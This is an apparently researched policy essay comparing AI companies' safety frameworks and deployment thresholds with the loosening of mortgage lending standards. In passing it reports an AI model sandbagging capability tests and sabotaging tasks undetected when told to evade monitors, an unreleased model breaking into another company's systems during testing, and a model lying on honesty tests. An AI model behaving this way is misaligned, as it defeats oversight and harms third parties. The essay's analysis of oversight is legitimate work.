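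The strongest security measures became recommendations for the industry. They are roughly Level 4 on a scale from the think tank RAND, which means protection against theft by state-level attackers.

Anthropic also replaced its thresholds for AI research. Under the old policy, a model would reach the next threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic (2026) wrote on February 10 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling out the capability was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with what had been the test for the next level up, which was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

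In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its own staff use, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If that reasoning depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and an independent trust must approve it. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it does not treat as binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company still finished one roadmap project, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

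### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. First, the tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace.

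Williams and Freund give the most detailed outside assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They stress that Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards and did not lower any already in place. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force an expensive pause. At first they disliked the revised policy, but they came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

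Their main worry is that Anthropic would now face less backlash for releasing a dangerous model. Breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but publishing a Risk Report in which it admits to high risk and defends the release probably would not. Other companies could also copy the weaker promises without the reports. Some people had taken the old promise as binding and felt misled, although the competitor clause had always made it conditional.

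The reasons Anthropic gave support some of the changes better than others. Collective action is a good argument for a competitor clause, but the 2024 policy already had a broad one, and the argument does not explain why Anthropic should be free to continue when it knows little about its rivals. Ambiguous tests are a reason to apply safeguards early, as Anthropic says it did, more than to stop promising them. Anthropic cited RAND's Level 5 as an impossible requirement, but the standard it turned into a recommendation was Level 4. A stronger argument is that companies have an incentive not to declare that they have reached a threshold, because a strict rule protects nobody if the company avoids admitting that it applies.

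Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone some way toward this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could still pause when no clause required it to. Anthropic did so in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.2 gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

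Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could give significant help toward weapons far worse than COVID-19. Under version 3.3, the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in version 3.1 and again in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and further acceleration is likely.

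Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Two years at threefold make ninefold, so the tools have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without them. Version 3.4 does not count this case because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may simply continue. As a result, a model that would otherwise cross the threshold could stay below it because progress slowed for other reasons.

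Version 3.4 also required Anthropic to share complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance, as before. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on December 2, 2026.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no clause about competitors. In April 2025 the company added one, explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), sets four conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the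 other developer's.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit by itself. Suppose a rival with 10 million users blocks 60 percent of dangerous requests, while OpenAI has 500 million users and blocks 95 percent. If one user in a million makes a dangerous request each day, the rival lets through 4 a day and OpenAI lets through 25. If OpenAI cuts its blocking rate to 70 percent, it is still more protective than the rival, but it now lets through 150, and the daily total rises from 29 to 154. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, so most of the protection depends on how well OpenAI judges that risk.

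The example assumes that people keep using the same model. A determined attacker would switch to the rival, so OpenAI's stricter safeguards would stop very little. The clause therefore makes more sense for deliberate attacks than for accidents such as harmful health advice, which Williams and colleagues expect to grow with the number of users. They also doubt that a company can accurately measure a rival's capabilities and safeguards when it struggles to measure its own. Small increases could also compound, since ten adjustments that each raise the risk by 3 percent raise it by 34 percent in total.

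OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the new version, objected that society could not be expected to deal with the most extreme forms of persuasion by itself. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer than the old and better on the dangers of models used inside the company, but found that it said too little about how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

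In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives two causes. An upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing. OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The reported reasons did not include rivals' behavior. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory when training its most capable models, which requires about 20 percent extra computing.

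### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its first framework, from 2024, did not compare the company's models with competitors'. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025. The September version still allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

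Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with what is already available, according to Williams and colleagues. Meta's Critical threshold applies only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival releases an equally dangerous model, Meta's model may no longer count as Critical, even though Meta's policy is the same and its model is no safer. This resembles a risk limit that loosens through model drift.

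A company can keep rivals' releases from moving its baseline by tying the baseline to a fixed date. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Since May 2026, Anthropic has measured help with new weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

### Which changes loosened the limits

The table classifies the main changes by their wording and the reasons the companies gave.

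| Change | Type | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: broader competitor clause | Loosening | An ordinary rival's weak safeguards became a sufficient reason |
| Anthropic, October 2024: up to six months between tests | Probably recalibration | Experience had shown that the shorter interval led to worse tests |
| Anthropic, October 2024: self-copying no longer triggers safeguards | Unclear | The company gave its judgment of the risk but no data |
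| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes more insiders | Loosening | The standard covers fewer attackers, and the company cited no new evidence |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no general promise to pause | Loosening | Fewer situations require a delay |
| Anthropic, February 2026: new AI-research threshold | Loosening | The next trigger needs a more capable model |
| Anthropic, February 2026: Risk Reports | Tightening | The company must explain more of its decisions |
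| Anthropic, April 2026: trust approves reviewers | Tightening | Management can't choose them alone |
| Anthropic, May 2026: new biological threshold | Unclear | Less severe weapons count, but the model needs rarer expertise |
| Anthropic, July 2026: revised AI-research threshold | Unclear | The effect depends on how fast AI would have advanced otherwise |
| OpenAI, April 2025: competitor clause | Loosening | The conditions limit it, but the first version had no such clause |
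| OpenAI, April 2025: manipulation dropped | Loosening | A risk lost its threshold |
| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | Unclear | An announcement has no clauses to compare |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: safeguards may depend on others | Loosening | Other developers' inaction became a possible excuse |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: that line removed | Tightening | The excuse disappeared, except for some security measures |

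For four of the seven loosenings, the policy itself mentions other developers. This evidence is more direct than most of the mortgage evidence, where investigators had to find the competitive motive in internal emails. But a company that wanted weaker rules for other reasons, such as cost, could also point to its rivals. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 of its policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen.

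The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, concludes in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally. The companies' own documents support this most clearly for Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 framework weakened its requirements through the competitor clause but kept the duty to halt development at the Critical level.

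These looser commitments may not amount to erosion. Anthropic announced them and promised to disclose when its models pose significant risks, whereas Countrywide's investors could not see how the loans it approved as exceptions were performing. Whether version 3.0 leads to erosion depends on the evidence behind each later model release.

### What the wording cannot show

A company can break a published rule without changing it, so outsiders cannot learn of such lapses by reading the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin its policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal danger, and it dropped the fixed margin from its new policy because nobody could yet measure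 it reliably.

The wording also can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the AI-research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Both statements can be true because the definition includes what Anthropic expects. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private company data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

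## What AI companies did when models reached a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back work on an advanced model in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage and rivals were close behind. The holds lasted weeks. In other cases, OpenAI, Google and xAI released models after interpreting their own rules in ways that critics disputed. No company is known to have publicly invoked a competitor clause.

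### Acting before the proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. The threshold for these safeguards concerned help with chemical, biological and similar weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic said it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. It announced no delay to the release.

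In June 2025, soon after Anthropic acted, OpenAI outlined extra safeguards for models approaching its own High level for biology, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from broad release because hackers might misuse it. That month OpenAI considered current safeguards sufficient for broad deployment of existing models and wanted tighter controls only for models trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity work, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. Anthropic's thresholds mainly concern weapons and AI research, so restricting Mythos seems to have gone beyond what its policy required.

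By November Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against cyberattacks and biological misuse, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research had to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. A split release costs a company less than a delay, because it can still sell the version with safeguards. But the protection then depends on how well the company checks its applicants.

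### OpenAI's four weeks with Astra

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met this threshold.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
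|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, after a security incident during the testing of other models |
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused Astra work that lacked stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the largest run |
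| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Began the release |

The evidence about Astra's abilities was fairly strong. The model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

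*OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report (Li, 2026), called the slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. OpenAI said its framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the July incident, and it might have ordered much of the other work without any written threshold. A model reaching a threshold when there had been no recent incident would be a better test of whether the rule itself restrains the company.

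OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for a halt to development until the company had specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that lacked its new controls, and it was still defining some of those controls in the following weeks. This may satisfy the rule, since Astra was only possibly Critical until September. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were adequate. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and company leaders, who are overseen by a board committee, can reject its advice.

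One of the main safeguards was training Astra to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers and account checks that should stop many attackers sooner.

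A second safeguard, monitoring the model's written reasoning, worked less well on Astra than on its predecessor. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on capability tests without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol when it had not been told to evade anything. OpenAI released Astra with more monitoring than before, even though each monitor could be easier to evade.

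### What the Astra safeguards cost

Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing OpenAI used for the inference it monitored (running a trained model, as opposed to updating it), not to its total computing. If a company used 4,000 of its 10,000 chips for monitored inference, monitoring would take about 800 more chips, or 8 percent of the total. The other costs are harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure.

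The precautions also burdened customers. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its competitive position because of the delay. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on most of the benchmarks OpenAI published. A company that still expects to lead after a four-week hold gives up much less than one that expects to fall behind, so the Astra case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it were losing.

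### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic reached its November 2026 finding on the AI-research threshold in stages. In its first prospectus, on October 26, the company warned that it might notice a large acceleration in its research only afterward. In a November 2 version, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded it. Zinner found no separate announcement from the company.

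Anthropic did not think Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing all its research staff, so the finding rested on the policy's other test, an observed or expected doubling of AI progress. In an August report, the company had estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The 1.5 percent gap between 1.97 and 2 is probably smaller than the error in any such estimate, so the decision depended on judgment.

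Basing decisions on forecasts makes sense, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check forecasts they haven't seen, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic kept out of its public assessment.

The finding also bears on the argument that strict rules discourage companies from admitting that a model has reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under the revised policy, when the threshold is met, Anthropic records AI development work more closely and does more security research, but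 delays only in some circumstances. Anthropic then declared the threshold met before any released model had reached it, as one would expect from Karnofsky's account. The company was about to list its shares, so liability to investors for misleading statements could also explain its candor.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, or how reliably the model behaves as intended. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if progress was too slow, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

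Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it limited internal use of one advanced model until it had done more testing, and paused the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers improved.

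Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and its rivals kept their pace, the delay would use up almost half the lead. The actual setback is less than six weeks because smaller experiments continued. Amodei expected them to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

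In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a company slightly ahead does better by racing if it expects its rival never to slow down. Anthropic may have held back anyway because it cares about more than profit, or because it hoped others would follow. It may also have expected a commercial benefit. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and that rivals then became more interested in the practice. If so, some employees favor stricter companies, much as strong insurers favored a stricter rating agency when S&P entered their market. The evidence is one executive's recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, and writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

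Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Shares can rise for many reasons in a single day, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

The company also began an experiment in which, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one, a 14-day wait loses 2.8 days of progress at the old pace, and a 60-day wait loses 12. The loss is small for now, but it grows with how much each new model speeds up research, and so does the temptation to drop the rule. Both the delay and the waiting period were voluntary, so the company could end either without amending its policy.

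### Releases that critics disputed

Other releases fit the pattern of erosion better. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety document until weeks later.

Gallagher describes three further cases for the Midas Project, a group that tracks broken and weakened safety promises. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the rule did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just inside the limit, though a single result that close could easily be due to chance.

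In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Two months earlier, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had reported the company's warning that its new models would likely reach that level. Critics argued that the High rating also required safeguards against a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability, which under its reading determines whether the safeguards are required.

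The question in Google's case was which model it had tested. In February 2026 an update to its Deep Think system scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its policy to run new risk evaluations after a material improvement. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, and later said that Google had done additional tests. A week afterward Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. This led Gallagher to suspect that the update had been running on the newer model all along, which is reasonable but unproven.

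OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day it released the model, so not every document in 2026 was late. It later corrected some health test scores and added warnings about what its alignment tests could establish. Figures on testing time are scarcer. The release came 27 days after the first Astra alarm, but that doesn't show how long outside testers had.

### Which thresholds loosened

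A mortgage threshold could loosen in five ways: a changed limit, an exception, a false input, model drift, or a customer's move to a laxer firm. The table compares the AI cases against the same five.

| Case | Did a threshold loosen? | Nearest mortgage parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, 2025 | In part | Changed limit: Anthropic narrowed the security standard that month |
| Limits on Mythos-class models | No sign of it | Applicants could give false information or turn to a laxer company |
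| OpenAI's Astra | Unclear | Possible drift: the monitors became easier to evade |
| Anthropic's AI-research finding | Not in this decision | None, though Anthropic had changed the definition in July |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | No, practice became stricter | None |
| xAI's coding model | Yes | Exception |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Probably | Exception, through a narrow reading of the rule |
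| Google's Deep Think | Possibly | Drift: old test results for a changed system |

Drift also affected OpenAI before the Astra decision. Constantin reports that the company's monitoring did not cover the model involved in the July incident because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI had decided what to monitor based on an outdated assumption about its models.

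No company in these cases is known to have falsified test results. But a model that can hide its abilities during a test could stay below a threshold it should have crossed. Astra hid its abilities only when OpenAI told it to.

The fact that no company has invoked a competitor clause is weak evidence that competition had little influence. OpenAI would have to acknowledge publicly that it had used its clause, so it probably has not. Anthropic's current policy does not promise a delay when a close rival has weak safeguards, so the company has little reason to invoke an exception. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, defended the rewritten policy by saying that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition in that case affected the rule itself. Countrywide's matching strategy had a similar effect, because once the lender adopted a rival's looser guideline,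 loans that followed it no longer counted as exceptions.

### A record written mostly by the companies

Eight cases at four companies are too few to estimate how often a threshold holds. The companies also supplied most of the facts. Amodei acknowledged this problem in September 2026 when he wrote of Anthropic's long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

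Companies have good reason to publicize a costly delay and little reason to publicize a waiver. Suppose they faced 20 threshold decisions, delayed in 5 and waived the rule in 15. If all 5 delays but only 2 of the waivers became public, the record would show a delay in 71 percent of cases (5 of 7), when the true rate was 25 percent. The mortgage documents had the opposite bias because investigators and plaintiffs selected them. Critics who track broken promises correct some of the bias in the AI record, but they can find a waiver only if it leaves a public trace, such as a missing safety document or a score above a published limit. A decision to skip a test or to stop looking for a dangerous ability may leave no public trace.

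## Which lessons carry over to AI deployment thresholds

The argument that AI thresholds will erode as mortgage limits did has four premises: companies set their own limits, each company can gain by loosening them, companies can interpret test results in their own favor, and most of the harm comes late or falls on other people. Some premises hold more strongly for AI than they did for mortgages, and others hold only for certain dangers.

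### Testing the premises

AI companies set their own safety thresholds, and nobody outside the company has to approve them, whereas even a subprime lender had to satisfy a loan buyer's guidelines and a rating agency's model. AI companies do face more public scrutiny. Anyone can compare two versions of a safety policy, while Countrywide's investors could not see how the loans it approved as exceptions were performing. But scrutiny works best on changes in wording and is much less effective against a lenient test whose results stay inside the company.

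By loosening its standards, a lender can keep an applicant it may otherwise lose to a competitor the same week. An AI company that loosens a threshold mainly saves time, which matters more the closer its rivals are. With only a few leading AI developers, they can watch each other and negotiate, which thousands of lenders and brokers could not, but a lead of a few weeks is also worth far more to them than one borrower was to a bank.

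Customers and employees may also reward caution. Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers, leading other companies to copy them. Some evidence supports this. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. But researchers told NPR that the program OpenAI launched in November fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), so competition seems to have improved OpenAI's promises more than its practices.

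Customers are also likely to reward only the kinds of safety they experience. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will pay for one that follows instructions. The bank gains nothing directly from a safeguard that stops a stranger from designing a virus, just as a home buyer gained nothing from a rule that protected a pension fund.

AI companies know much less about their risks than lenders did. Freddie Mac could score 700 old loans and count the foreclosures over the next three years. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the thresholds describe, so there are no losses to count, and a clean record proves little. If every release carried the same probability p of catastrophe, the chance of n releases without one would be

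(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release has the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, a company could therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 10 percent per release.

Without losses to measure, a company that loosens a threshold can't easily prove that the change is a sound recalibration. It can cite laboratory trials, attempted misuse and near misses, but not the outcome that the threshold exists to prevent. Critics can't easily prove the company wrong either, because they have no equivalent of the mortgage default rate.

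A mortgage limit also applied to thousands of loans a year, while a deployment threshold applies to a few models. An AI company therefore can't waive a third of its thresholds without noticing, but a single waiver could be enough to cause a disaster. Slow erosion is more likely in the safeguards that operate after release, and the mortgage evidence applies almost directly to these because they judge individual cases. Filters check each request, and staff decide which organizations may use a less restricted model. Suppose a company approves 200 of the first 1,000 applicants and 600 of the next 1,000 under the same written criteria. The later applicants may be more trustworthy, or the staff may have become less strict. The company can find out by tracking what happens after borderline approvals, as a careful lender does with its exceptions.

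Some AI dangers take longer than others to cause visible harm. The break-in at Hugging Face came to light within weeks, and NPR reports that Altman's promise followed the publication of its details. Help with a biological weapon might stay hidden until somebody used the weapon, and the harm could be irreversible. Lenders tightened their limits after the crash, too late to prevent millions of foreclosures, but nobody can recall stolen model weights or undo a pandemic. Mortgage lenders and regulators learned mostly from failure, so their record is a poor guide to risks where the first failure may leave no chance to recover.

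The mortgage record is better evidence of how AI thresholds could erode than of how likely they are to erode. It also helps in judging remedies, because several of those proposed for AI resemble ones that regulators tried in finance.

### Judges the company does not choose

Rating agencies and appraisers depended for work on the firms whose deals they judged. The best evidence on how to break this dependence comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly emissions audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

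Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often at a price below the cost of taking the measurements. Under this system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. This happened even though the existing rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

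For a randomly chosen half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed four things at once:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the work and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated some of the measurements without warning, with a 20 percent chance of a repeat.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

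False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest people. Those plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment and central payment would have worked without the repeat measurements. The repeats were a serious threat to auditors who falsified readings. If each reading had an independent 20 percent chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified ten would have had an 89 percent chance of at least one being checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An inspector can measure the same chimney again two weeks later, and a second team can rerun a test of an AI model's abilities. But the second team can't measure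 whether a company was right to call the remaining risk acceptable.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing independent evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI signed up four organizations, including METR and the nonprofit lab Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, which already has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The table compares three of these arrangements with the experiment.

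| Judge | Who chose it | Money and other ties | What the judged company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors in the Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | Flat fee from a central pool | Nothing in the report, which also goes to the regulator |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides workspace | Confidential details, and all results on models used only internally |
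| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate | Details in narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays it directly, and it is a major customer | No industry standard exists yet |

None of the AI evaluators is randomly assigned or centrally paid, which Anthropic accepts is a weakness. By Stanciuc's account, the company says that the money should come from a common pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

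Outside assessors also have different access at Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's six researchers at Anthropic have company laptops and roughly the internal tools its own risk staff use. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). At OpenAI, none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages, and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, a safety researcher told NPR. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist and that it expects to deepen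 these relationships.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had also published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. Time for repairs is sensible when a finding could help an attacker. Letting the company choose the questions is riskier, because an honest assessor can then miss the worst problem.

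Refusing a fee, as Transluce did, removes one motive for leniency, but an evaluator still depends on the company to invite it back. Transluce hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not yet settled the terms with OpenAI. However, it has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Investors in mortgage securities had no comparable disclosure and could not see which rating agencies an issuer had consulted and dropped.

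Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But bank examiners answer to a government that can order changes, while an evaluator such as METR can only publish its findings. Examiners can also underestimate a danger, as Fannie Mae's examiners did with its Alt-A loans in the examination for 2005. A central pool for AI evaluators would copy more of what worked in Gujarat, though assigning them at random would change little while so few organizations can do the evaluations, and METR already works with both companies.

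### What the laws require

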